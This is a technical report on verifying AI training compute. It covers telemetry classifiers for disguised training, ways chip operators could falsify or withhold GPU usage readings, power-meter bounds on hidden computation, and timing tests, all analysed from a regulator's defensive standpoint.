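Profiling counters give far more detail than NVML, but *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check the size of a model during inference, not to detect whether a chip is training. A cloud customer could use such a check to find out whether a provider is running a model as large as the one the customer paid for.

A model's dimensions affect how much arithmetic its kernels do and how many bytes they load, and the method relies on this. *Wave*, sept-usc's code repository for the study, describes tests of whether readings of these quantities could confirm or refute a claimed minimum or maximum size. The readings came from two consumer GPUs and an H100, with models based on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. The maximum-size tests also included models that an operator had restructured to look smaller.

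Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, and they acknowledge that this figure is not directly comparable with their own. They also attribute a slowdown of 1,200–5,300% to WAVE, but that range needs some caution because it rests on their account. The WAVE repository has scripts that measure the slowdown with a single timing metric and with the full set of counters, but its description gives no percentages.

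DCGM's low-overhead metrics, such as tensor activity and NVLink traffic, may be a useful compromise. Rahman and Tajdari expect these metrics to make disguised training easier to detect but did not include them in the experiment.

Readings from outside the GPU could also help. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those from a smart plug during 49 workloads. Some disguises made the CPU work much harder, and only the smart plug recorded the extra power use. Power use outside the GPU rose to between 180 and 230 watts under these disguises, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

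### Follow-up studies

No one is known to have independently replicated Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, although they have released their code and invited others to try to defeat the classifier. The closest follow-ups are Kimpson's study and Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Both measured the current in a single H200's power cable with a probe that the verifier would own.

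Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models it had not seen. They then made 680 recordings of training with four kinds of disguise. For three of the four, the classifier detected at least 99% of the disguised training, even when its own training data excluded the disguise being tested.

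The fourth disguise again used a lightweight form of fine-tuning, and the classifier caught it only 48–88% of the time. Detection rose to at least 98% when the researchers added a rule that detects the brief drop in power when a training program updates the model's parameters. They set the rule's threshold so that it mislabeled none of their recordings of inference or non-AI work. Its false-alarm rate could be higher on a wider range of customer workloads.

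These results appear better than those from NVML for a similar disguise, but the two experiments used different hardware, models and versions of the disguise. Rahman and Tajdari's average accuracy for all 20 unseen families was 92.2%. Gargiulo and Kulp give their average for unseen disguises as 98.2%, which was the overall accuracy.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. With the same slowdown, the 29-day training run in the earlier example would take between 40 and 94 days, which an operator with spare time or chips might accept. The hardest disguise also uses lightweight fine-tuning, which can change only a limited set of the model's parameters and is therefore less useful for training a large new model from scratch.

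Kimpson's results raise doubts about whether a classifier will work on types of inference it has not seen. He tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one trained on disguises caught all three of his recordings of training running alongside inference, but it also labelled every window of prefill as training. The one trained only on ordinary work mislabelled 2.4% of the prefill windows, but completely missed one of the three disguised runs. A verifier could not have predicted from the classifiers themselves which of these errors to expect.

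Kimpson proposes checking instead whether the chip's activity matches the work that the operator declared. The verifier first records examples of the declared work on the operator's own chip, and software then flags anything that looks different. Setting this up requires no examples of disguised training. In Kimpson's tests, the software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing disguised training, across five kinds of disguise. These disguises did not include the lightweight fine-tuning that caused the most trouble in the other two studies, and Kimpson did not adapt any of them to evade his detector.

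The declared-work approach can also fail without warning. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of declared work used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed the hardest of his disguised runs and raised no extra alarms on declared work. The verifier would therefore have to make sure that the operator wasn't training during the recordings. It would also have to record every kind of work the operator wanted to declare, which could be a long list at a commercial data centre. Kimpson used one small language model, so his study doesn't show how well the method would work with such variety.

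### From detecting training to counting it

None of these classifiers counts operations. If one correctly identified 10,000 chips as having spent a day training, a verifier would know the chip-hours but would still have to estimate utilisation, so the total number of operations would remain uncertain by about a factor of three. Disguises increase the uncertainty because the flagged time may include other work that the operator mixed in to hide the training.

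The verifier would also have to work out which chips were training the same model. Legal thresholds apply to each model, so training one model on 10,000 chips has different legal consequences from training 1,000 small models on the same number of chips. Classifying each chip separately can't distinguish those cases.

The workloads that a telemetry classifier labels as training also differ from those that the law counts as training compute. The European Commission counts the generation of synthetic training data, which is inference, and excludes failed experiments, which look like training. Reinforcement learning, which California's threshold includes, can also involve long periods of inference, because the model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. A verifier could use a classifier to find chips whose use needs explaining, but would still need records of what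 the work was for.

The largest machine in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment had eight GPUs, while a frontier training run may use tens of thousands across many machines. They expect heavy communication to keep large-scale training distinctive, but the connections between machines differ from those inside one machine. They also did not test data processing, inference services with many simultaneous users, or disguises that rewrite the low-level programs running on the GPU. AI chips from AMD, Google and Huawei would need separate tests.

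### Protecting the readings

Rahman and Tajdari assume that an operator that owns the chips can neither switch off or alter the NVML readings nor feed false ones to the monitor. To make that true in practice, they set out three requirements for a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a function built into the chip to help verify or enforce rules on its use:

- The monitor must read the signals through a path that the operator cannot tamper with, such as protected firmware on the GPU. Otherwise the operator's software could return forged values.
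- The chip must sign the readings before they leave for the verifier, with protection against replay.
- The hardware must check the monitoring software when it starts, including the classifier itself. An operator could otherwise install a version that labels all work as inference.

Rahman and Tajdari did not build any of these protections, so their detection rates apply to a system that does not yet exist for operators that own their chips. Other researchers have looked for measurements that need fewer protections. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) studies timing and memory tests for cases where the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer. Gargiulo and Kulp prefer an external probe because the operator's software cannot change what it measures. The verifier would still need physical access to the chips and a way to protect the probe, and they expect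 this would probably require inspectors to monitor the site continuously.

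## How can an operator falsify or withhold software-based counts?

An operator that controls a GPU's host computer can change the chip's readings, reset its counters or stop the reports. The readings normally pass through several programs on that computer before they reach anyone else, and a remote verifier has no separate record of what the GPU reported.

Researchers who study hardware rules for AI treat operators' control over existing counters as a basic limitation. O'Gara and colleagues write that users can directly control and reset a chip's performance counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* states that a host with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress them, and that even the H100 has no sealed log, a record that nobody can alter afterwards. Both works state this as background and do not demonstrate an attack, but the way monitoring software is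 arranged makes the claim plausible.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is a useful example because it already sends readings from customers' GPUs to an outside party. It became generally available in May 2026, free, for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre GPUs, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. The customer installs a monitoring program, called an agent, on each machine, and it sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. The service is meant to help customers find faults and idle chips, not to check whether customers are honest.

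The agent collects most of what a verifier would want. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists power, temperature, clock speeds, tensor activity, NVLink traffic, and each GPU's serial number and firmware version. It also lists separate tensor-core readings for integer, half-precision and double-precision arithmetic, which would reduce doubt about number formats. With accurate copies of these readings, a verifier could apply the formula C = A × f × K × t to every chip that reports.

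NVIDIA describes the service as opt-in and the data as "customer managed and customizable". An administrator enrols each machine with a token from the customer's own account. NVIDIA's *Usage* explains that the administrator can later cancel the enrolment, after which the agent sends NVIDIA nothing. The administrator can also keep a machine enrolled but have it report less. NVIDIA's *Configuration* lists settings that leave usage metrics out of the reports, switch off particular groups of readings, or lengthen the reporting interval from the default of one minute to as much as 24 hours.

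These settings are sensible for a company monitoring its own machines, but a regulator that relied on the same service would let the operator choose what to show. The dashboard covers only enrolled machines, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, so the regulator would also have no sign of any that were left out. A smuggler would have little reason to enrol smuggled GPUs. Even if NVIDIA discovered some through the service, it could not switch them off, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out.

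### The path of a reading

Suppose a GPU's tensor cores are active in 40% of clock cycles during one minute. NVIDIA's *Architecture* shows this reading passing from the GPU through the driver, NVML and DCGM to the agent, which can send it over the network. The table adds the firmware inside the GPU and the verifier's own records.

| Link | Who controls it | Possible failures | What would prevent them |
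|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or counter | The vendor designs it, but the owner has physical access | Altered value, reset | Tamper resistance, and a total that can only increase |
| GPU firmware | The vendor writes and signs it, and the owner installs it | Altered value from a flawed or outdated version | Attestation of the version, and prompt repair of flaws |
| Driver and NVML | Whoever administers the host | Altered value, reset, silence | For altered values, a signature that the GPU adds before the reading reaches the host |
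| DCGM and the agent | Whoever administers the host | Altered value, replay, another chip's data, silence | For false data, a signed report containing the chip's identity and the verifier's nonce |
| Network | The operator and its internet provider | Silence, or interference by outsiders | Encryption against outsiders, and numbered reports that make gaps visible |
| Verifier's records | The verifier | A silent chip that nobody notices | A register of chips and a rule for missing data |

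Signing a reading protects it only from later changes. If altered driver software changes the 40% to 30% before it is signed, every later program passes on 30%, and the verifier's count for that minute is a quarter too low. Fleet Intelligence encrypts the connection to NVIDIA's cloud, which protects the data from outsiders but not from the operator, who controls the machine at one end. The enrolment credentials show that the sender belongs to a customer's account, but not that a particular chip produced a particular number.

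An operator could falsify a report using only real measurements. Servers often have eight GPUs, so dishonest software could report an idle chip's readings under a busy chip's serial number. It could also send readings from a quiet hour yesterday as today's. A search for physically impossible values, like the one Cankur and colleagues ran on Perlmutter, would detect neither.

A verifier could check whether the readings are consistent with one another. Very low tensor activity alongside near-maximum power draw would need an explanation, though it could be legitimate, since memory traffic also uses power. This check would catch a careless operator that changed only one reading. But the same software carries the tensor activity, power, temperature and clock readings, so a careful operator could replace them all with a consistent set.

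NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so customers can confirm what the program collects. This helps a verifier less, because an operator could change its own copy, and published code does not prove which version a machine is running. The driver and NVML also handle each reading before the agent receives it, so even an unmodified agent could send false data.

### What the GPU signs

Fleet Intelligence uses signatures from the GPU that cover the chip's firmware and configuration, but NVIDIA does not describe any such signature on the usage readings. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the firmware and configuration signatures daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail.

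Passing the check would largely rule out an imitation chip or doctored firmware at that moment, but the check doesn't cover the software on the host. A GPU could pass its daily check, and the driver could still report 30% tensor activity instead of the actual 40% for the rest of the day.

According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer GPUs that are not in confidential-computing mode. Hopper chips such as the H100 can send readings to the service without attestation.

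### Motherboards that under-reported power

A chip can also receive false data about itself. TechPowerUp's *HWInfo's Power Reporting Deviation Sensor Reveals How Motherboard Makers are Cheating Ryzen* (2020) reports that the hardware-monitoring program HWiNFO added a feature in June 2020 to detect this on desktop computers with AMD's Ryzen processors.

These AMD processors relied on the motherboard to measure their power draw. The motherboard sent a number between 0 and 255, and the processor converted it into an electric current using a reference value from the motherboard's maker. If the maker declared too low a reference value, the processor underestimated its power draw and ran faster than AMD's limits were meant to allow. On a processor with an 88-watt limit, declaring 60% of the correct value would raise the effective limit to about 147 watts.

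The fullest account is The Stilt's HWiNFO forum post, *Explaining the AMD Ryzen "Power Reporting Deviation" -metric in HWiNFO*. In a test on one motherboard, halving the reference value cut the reported power from 141 to 92 watts, although the processor was running slightly faster and hotter. The Stilt accused at least two of the largest motherboard makers of doing this deliberately to outperform competitors, and wrote that AMD had pressed the makers it caught to stop.

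Independent tests suggested that the problem was real but less common. Tom's Hardware's *Tested* compared reported power with measurements at the power connectors of three motherboards. One, running firmware supplied to reviewers, reported about 60 watts when the measured figure was about 165. Even if the loss before the processor was as high as about 15%, roughly 140 watts would remain, more than twice the reported figure. Newer firmware largely closed the gap, and Tom's Hardware could not say whether the under-reporting had been deliberate or a mistake. The other two motherboards showed no serious under-reporting and sometimes reported slightly too much power. HWiNFO's new feature could also exaggerate the problem, apparently because it ignored legitimate adjustments for each motherboard's circuits.

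The case involved desktop processors, and the alleged motive was speed rather than evasion of a rule. But NVIDIA's GPUs also depend on a part outside the processor, the small resistor on the circuit board, for their power readings. Someone who altered the board could make every power reading too low by the same percentage, and a signature added inside the chip would then authenticate a false number. O'Gara and colleagues make the general point that a secure signing module cannot correct bad input. A counter inside the processor that tracked arithmetic operations would not depend on the board in this way.

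### Cloud tenants and owners

A cloud tenant, who rents chips in someone else's data centre, usually cannot falsify readings because the provider administers the host. The tenant can disguise its programs, or split a large job among several providers so that none sees the total, but each provider's readings of its own chips remain accurate.

An owner physically holds the chips and controls everything from the driver to the edge of its network. Existing telemetry is therefore much better evidence about a tenant than about an owner, even when the chips and monitoring software are identical.

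Some tenants have more control than this. NVIDIA offers Fleet Intelligence to cloud tenants as well as owners, and installing the agent requires full administrator rights, so some tenants evidently run the system software on the machines they rent. Their providers would need to measure usage where the tenant's software could not interfere. When several tenants use parts of one GPU, the provider may have an accurate total but still struggle to work out how much each tenant used.

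The reliability of a provider's evidence also depends on its independence from the customer. A cloud company may not want to report a large customer for fear of losing its business. Some companies, including Google, both train their own models and run a cloud business. When such a company reports on its own training, the verifier should treat it as the chips' owner, even if its departments call each other customer and provider.

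### Withholding reports

An operator can withhold readings more easily than it can falsify them, because a missing report looks like an outage, while invented data has to withstand scrutiny.

Systems run by honest operators also lose data. NVIDIA says that by default its agent retries a failed report up to three times, and that each report covers only the last minute of metrics. A network fault that outlasts the retries could therefore leave a gap in NVIDIA's records, although the machine keeps the data for 24 hours. If DCGM stops working, the agent loses many of its GPU readings but can continue to report on the rest of the machine. A verifier could then receive regular messages from a server without learning what its GPUs were doing.

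Broken hardware causes longer gaps. At the failure rate that Erben and colleagues give, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 48 hardware failures a day. If each failure took an eight-GPU server offline for five days, about 1,900 GPUs, or roughly 2% of the cluster, would be offline at any time. The true share may be much lower, since many failures need only a restart. Still, a verifier could not dismiss an operator's claim that 2% of its GPUs were broken.

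Suppose 2% of the chips in the cluster send no reports for 90 days, but are in fact working at 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, which is 40% of their peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the hidden work is:

2,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^24 operations

In 90 days, 2,000 silent chips would perform 62% of the operations needed to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold. They would reach it in 145 days, while about 3,200 silent chips would reach it in 90. The whole cluster would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a verifier that only checked whether the total looked plausible would probably not notice the missing 2%.

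The operator could hide the same amount of work by withholding data from all 100,000 chips for 29 minutes a day. The share of missing data would still be 2%, but the gaps would look like a fault in the monitoring system instead of broken chips. A verifier should examine the pattern of the gaps as well as their total. Training a large model usually requires fast connections between chips, so missing data from 2,000 chips on one fast network is more suspicious than missing data from 2,000 chips scattered around the site. An innocent fault, such as a failed network switch, could also cause that pattern.

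### Rules for missing data

The effect of a missing report depends on what the verifier assumes about it. If the verifier counts missing time as zero use, the operator can lower its total by withholding reports. If the verifier instead fills each gap with the chip's recent average, the operator could run some chips lightly for a few weeks, then withhold their reports and use them heavily.

If chips that don't report were counted as running at full capacity, withholding counts would normally give the operator a higher total than honest reporting. With a peak of 10^15 operations a second each, the 2,000 chips would add 1.6 × 10^25 operations, two and a half times what they really did. The calculation would have to use the peak rate of the chip's fastest number format, or an operator could still gain by withholding counts while running 8-bit arithmetic at more than half its peak. Chips that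 stopped working when their licence lapsed would also discourage operators from withholding counts.

The full charge could be harsh on an honest operator. If the 2,000 chips were broken, the operator would have to account for 1.6 × 10^25 operations that never took place, which is more than the EU threshold. The rule could cancel the charge when the operator proved that a chip was out of service. Warranty returns could sometimes provide the proof, and NVIDIA already cites these returns as one reason for collecting serial numbers. Legal thresholds also apply to individual models, so the rule would have to specify which model the charge belonged to.

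A cumulative counter would settle many of these disputes without any assumption about what the chip did during the gap. If a chip's lifetime total was 5.0 × 10^21 operations before a 90-day gap in reporting and 8.1 × 10^21 afterwards, it performed 3.1 × 10^21 operations in between. The counter must be monotonic, meaning that it never decreases. NVIDIA describes the GPU's lifetime totals of memory errors as monotonic, but the energy counter is not. The verifier would learn nothing about the gap if the chip never reported again.

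A verifier also needs a registry of chips to notice that one has disappeared. O'Gara and colleagues propose a registry that holds each chip's public key, so that a verifier can check the chip's signed statements against a record of ownership. Fleet Intelligence's inventory cannot serve as the registry because customers decide which machines to enrol. A registry built from sales records would be more complete, but it would lose track of smuggled chips and would have to include the many chips already sold.

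The chips themselves might help fill gaps in the registry. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that confirm one another's identity before exchanging data, though their purpose is to limit the size of clusters. If each reporting chip also listed the chips it had communicated with, a verifier could discover non-reporting chips on the same network, but not a separate cluster in which no chip reported.

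Inspections can test the operator's explanation for chips the verifier knows are missing. Suppose an inspector checks a random 50 of the 2,000 chips the operator says are broken. If 10% are secretly working, the sample has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are working, the chance falls to about 40%. The inspector would have to arrive without warning, or the operator could switch the chips off first.

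O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding video surveillance and tamper-evident seals, but note limits on how thorough inspections can be. An inspector can usually see only whether a chip is running on the day of the visit. A chip that is idle that day may have been busy all the previous month, and without a trustworthy cumulative counter the inspector would be unlikely to find out.

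## Can power meters or timing tests check the operator's figures?

Power meters and timing tests both work without relying on the chip's own counters. A trusted power meter can limit how much computing an operator hides, but only loosely. In one experiment, an A100 did almost twice as much hidden arithmetic as declared arithmetic without using a suspicious amount of energy. In a timing test, the verifier gives a chip a task and measures how long the answer takes. This can show that the chip is probably busy, but not how much work it has done.

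*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a verification scheme with six layers, one of which includes power meters. One layer uses security features built into the chips. Two use equipment outside the chips: network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, and analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A complete version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, so an operator would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues expect the layers based on people to be ready first, and warn that operators will probably be able to get round the technical ones until researchers have made much more progress.

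Meters can help a verifier check that known data centres do only the work their operators declare. They can also test some excuses for missing reports. If an operator says that 2,000 chips are broken, a meter on the chips' power supply would show whether they are drawing power. Meters cannot find a data centre that the verifier does not know about, which is a job for whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

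### From energy to operations

Kimpson and colleagues describe the energy that a chip uses over some period as:

E = r × C + E₀

A meter on the power supply measures only the total energy the chip uses. That total depends on the number of operations, the average energy per operation, and the overhead, which is the energy the chip would use even if it did no arithmetic. The operator controls both the energy per operation and the overhead, so the same reading could come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

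A chip uses energy each time one of its circuits switches between 0 and 1, so the energy per operation depends on how much switching the operation causes. Wider number formats cause more switching because they use more circuitry, and fetching data from more distant memory adds to it. Multiplying zeros causes little switching, while numbers whose bits all flip at every step cause the most. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and the energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage.

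Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects by running the same matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, values and memory location. Energy use ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule, or pJ) per operation for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 pJ, 24.8 times as much, for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip every bit. One joule could therefore power anywhere from 51 billion to 1.3 trillion operations.

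Number format had the largest effect, changing the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Data values changed it by a factor of 1.88 and memory location by only 4%. Kimpson and colleagues expect location to matter much more in programs that spend most of their time moving data. They could not set the chip's clock, so they did not measure the effect of voltage, but they estimate from the physics of the chip that voltage would add a factor of about 1.5.

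### How much work a power meter could miss

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much hidden work could go unnoticed if the verifier has only a perfect meter and a trustworthy declaration. They assume the verifier has confirmed by some other method that the declared work ran, and in the declared number format. The verifier raises an alarm only if the chip used more energy than the declared work could have required.

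An operator can exploit this rule by running the declared work as cheaply as possible and keeping the overhead low. The verifier must allow for an honest operator who did neither, so the energy saved is available for hidden work. The operator then makes the hidden operations as cheap as possible too. The largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot rule out is:

β(h) = min[s × h + b, (1 − h) × γ]

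Both β and h are fractions of the chip's capacity, meaning the number of operations it could do in the period at its peak rate for the declared format. The declared work takes up the fraction h, and the hidden work can take up at most β. The first expression in the brackets is the limit set by energy and the second is the limit set by time, and the smaller one applies. The other symbols are:

- s = (r_max − r_min) / r_hidden. Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation.
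- b = ΔP₀ / (r_hidden × F). Here ΔP₀ is the gap between the highest and lowest plausible overhead, in watts, and F is the chip's peak rate in the declared format.
- γ is the peak rate in the hidden work's format divided by F.

In the main A100 case, the operator declares 16-bit work and hides 8-bit work. The 16-bit multiplications used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation. Kimpson and colleagues estimated the energy used by hidden work by adding increasing amounts of it to a fixed quantity of declared work and measuring how fast the energy rose. They got 0.53 pJ per operation and used the lower end of the margin of error, 0.51 pJ. The chip's overhead ranged from 62.9 watts when cold to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5% error in the readings increased the width of this range from 33.3 to 41.2 watts.

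With a peak of 312 × 10^12 operations a second, s is about 2.14 and b about 0.26. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so γ is 2. As the declared work increases, more undeclared work can be hidden in the energy total, but there is less time to do it. The energy and time limits meet when h is about 0.42, and β is highest there, at about 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the chip does 8-bit operations faster than the 16-bit operations that define its capacity.

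In one hour, the chip could do 1.12 × 10^18 operations in the 16-bit format. The declared work uses 42% of that, or 4.7 × 10^17 operations. Running these operations at 1.10 pJ each instead of 2.19 pJ saves about 514,000 joules, and keeping the overhead at its minimum saves another 148,000. Together, the savings are enough energy for 1.3 × 10^18 hidden operations at 0.51 pJ each. The chip can just fit these into the remaining 58% of the hour.

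An operator could get this much cover from an ordinary training workload, because β is at least about 0.69 across the normal utilisation range for training, 20% to 60%.

The figure of 1.16 is a theoretical maximum that a real operator might not be able to reach. The calculation sets every quantity to the value that helps the operator most, and there may be no program that achieves all these values at once. It also uses the chip's published peak rates, and with the rates that Kimpson and colleagues achieved, the maximum falls to 0.91.

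They also tested the method in practice, comparing an honest run with a cheating one over ten seconds. Both did the same declared work, but the cheating run used values that took less energy to process and filled some of the spare time with 8-bit arithmetic. In one pair, the honest run used an average of 1,291 joules and the cheating run 1,279, even though the cheating run also did about 35,000 hidden matrix multiplications. The most work they hid was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, while the declared work took up 0.216. The true limit on hidden work for this A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

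Even 0.41 may overstate how much useful work an operator could hide. The hidden operations used about 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. Kimpson and colleagues also measured part of a real language model running in 8-bit arithmetic, which used at least 2.53 pJ per operation. At that rate, the same energy would have been enough to use only about 0.09 of the chip's capacity.

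### What would tighten the limit

A verifier could reduce β by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Each row of the table includes the conditions in the rows above it.

| Condition | Effect on the calculation | Highest β |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier has checked the declared number format | Declared work costs 1.10–2.19 pJ per operation | 1.16 |
| The verifier repeats the declared work on its own chips, under the same conditions | The uncertainty in that cost shrinks to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
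| The hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads that the researchers measured | The cheapest hidden operation costs 2.53 pJ instead of 0.51 | 0.071 |
| The chip had a program and its data loaded throughout | The uncertainty in overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Repeating the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed the operator used. Otherwise the operator could claim to have used a faster, less efficient setting, and β would stay at about 1. The chip could report its clock speed in a signed message, the site could lock the clock speed of all its chips, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's radio emissions. Kimpson and colleagues judge that none of these methods is ready for use.

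The remaining uncertainty of 0.05 pJ is also an assumption. The 2–3% agreement between A100s supports it when the verifier and the operator use the same chip model. With a different chip model, the uncertainty would probably be larger, and an uncertainty of 0.2 pJ would raise β from 0.34 to about 0.54.

The biggest reduction after that depends on what the operator is hiding. The two measured workloads were versions of one layer from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, processing real text. It is reasonable to rule out multiplication by zeros, which computes nothing, but two workloads are too few to establish that all useful work uses at least 2.53 pJ. Assuming instead that the operator wants to train a frontier model, and therefore needs 16-bit numbers, would lower β from 1.16 to 0.66 when the verifier has checked only the format, and from 0.34 to 0.23 when it has also repeated the work.

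Even if every condition is met, there might still be room for a large training run. The example cluster of 100,000 chips could do 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 29 days at its peak rate, and 0.059 of that is about 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. This is a rough illustration, since Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their formula to many chips. An operator could divide the declared work unevenly among the chips, and nobody has worked out how much that would help the operator.

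The results come from a single GPU model. The energy readings come from the chip's own counter, which is acceptable in a laboratory where nobody is cheating. An external meter would also record the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which adds to the uncertainty in overhead. By the same formula, another 10 watts of uncertainty per chip would raise the lowest β from 0.059 to about 0.072.

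The measurements of declared work also covered only clock speeds between 1.335 and 1.41 billion cycles a second. A real operator could choose a much slower and more efficient setting, so the true range of energy per operation is probably wider than the measured one.

### Can training escape its energy cost?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use physically limits every attempt to disguise training as inference. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference because of the backward pass. They conclude that it also takes three times as much energy, so an operator can shift its energy use around or train less, but cannot make training use as little energy as inference. They suggest that energy readings may become more important as operators learn to defeat other signals.

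The argument is fairly strong when applied to energy per token. To train on a token with no more energy than inference uses, an operator would have to cut the energy per operation to a third. The 24.8-fold range on the A100 shows that such a cut is physically possible, but most of that range came from changing the number format, and some came from multiplying zeros, which is useless for training. With 16-bit numbers, the range was only twofold, even with zeros included.

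A power meter records joules per hour, not joules per token. Suppose an A100 does 4.5 × 10^17 operations in an hour with a model of 7 billion parameters. That is enough to process 32 million tokens in inference or 10.7 million in training. If both kinds of work use the same energy per operation, an operator could train on 10.7 million tokens, declare 32 million tokens of inference, and the meter reading would match the declaration.

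To catch this, the verifier would need an independent token count or proof that the declared inference took place. Kimpson and colleagues assume such proof in their calculation because a power meter can't provide it. Even with proof, a small amount of training might go undetected. If an operator ran a million tokens of inference and also trained the same model on 50,000 tokens, the training would add 15% to the arithmetic. The energy used by 16-bit work can vary by much more than that for innocent reasons.

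Rahman and Tajdari also cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres, where inference used less power than training. Those measurements show how customers normally use chips, but an operator that wanted to hide training could run it more slowly or make its inference use more power.

A training run of a given size needs a minimum amount of energy. At 2.53 pJ per operation, the 10^25 operations of the EU threshold would take about 7,000 megawatt-hours, not counting overhead. Even at 0.51 pJ, they would take about 1,400. If these figures held for every chip and clock setting, a verifier could be confident that a site that had used only 1,000 megawatt-hours had not crossed the threshold. Energy use alone would not show whether a site that had used 10,000 had crossed it.

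### Other uses for an external meter

Estimating operations from energy is one of three ways Baker and colleagues suggest using physical sensors to account for computing. They warn that there is no simple way to calculate a chip's rate of computation from such measurements.

Another approach uses the meter only to count the hours that chips are active. The verifier then calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken if the operator ran it efficiently, and asks the operator to account for any excess. In the example cluster, meters would show 100,000 chips active for 29 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. If the operator declared 7.5 × 10^25 operations and the verifier believed 40% utilisation was achievable, the declared work would explain only 52 million chip-hours. The unexplained quarter would match the share of the work that the operator had not declared.

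An honest operator whose chips really achieved 30% utilisation would leave the same gap. Baker and colleagues propose basing the assumed utilisation on what operators achieve in practice and offering technical help to those that fall short. The operator could object that this gives an outsider influence over how it runs its business, and a rival could benefit from the advice.

The third approach compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. This is closer to classifying the work than to counting it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) applies a version of this approach to the power supply of a whole site. Chips training a large model together alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the paper's software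 tracks it even as its timing drifts.

In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed only two power readings a second. The most effective of eight disguises varied the amount of work in each cycle and escaped detection in up to 73% of the recordings. Over a full day, however, the software detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale training tests, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

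These results suggest that a slow, inexpensive meter may be more useful for detecting a large training run than for measuring its size. But the power data came from a mathematical model instead of a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm also triggered the detector. A verifier would need recordings from real sites before relying on either percentage.

A verifier that wanted to classify work and also limit its quantity might need two sensors on each power cable. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used to classify work on an H200 measures rapid changes in current, but it does not respond to steady current and so cannot measure total energy.

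The position of the meter also matters. A few standard meters could cover a whole data centre, but the verifier would have to subtract the energy used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Measuring each chip separately would remove most of the resulting uncertainty, but Baker and colleagues note that it might require redesigned servers, with thousands of sensors between the chips and their power supplies. A meter on each server is a possible compromise.

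An operator could try to bypass the meters, wherever they are, with hidden cables or unmetered generators. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident casings, cameras, and checks that the cooling equipment and heat output match the recorded power. Inspectors could read the meters on site under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do with their instruments, so that no data leaves the building without the operator seeing it.

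*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simpler use, called power accounting. The verifier compares a site's actual power draw with the amount expected from the type and number of its declared chips. A large excess would suggest undeclared chips. But if the undeclared chips made up only 2% of the cluster, normal variation in the power used by the other 98% could easily hide them.

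### Timing and memory tests

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tests a method that requires no sensors. The verifier sends a GPU a task containing a nonce, then checks whether the answer is correct and how long it took. Other work on the GPU should delay the answer by competing for processors or memory.

There are four tests:

- **Proof of work:** The GPU searches by trial and error for an input whose hash, a short digital fingerprint, falls below a target number. The search uses a lot of memory as well as processing. Luck affects the time greatly, so the verifier needs many results.
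- **Verifiable delay function:** The GPU repeatedly squares very large numbers. Each step needs the result of the last one, so adding processors does not speed up a chain of steps, and the times are much more consistent.
- **Matrix puzzle:** The GPU multiplies grids of 32,768 by 32,768 numbers on its tensor cores. Each multiplication takes about 7 × 10^13 operations. The verifier can check the result with random tests that need roughly two thousand times fewer.
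- **Memory residency:** The verifier first fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, it asks for a hash that requires reading scattered parts of that data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch it over the slower PCIe link.

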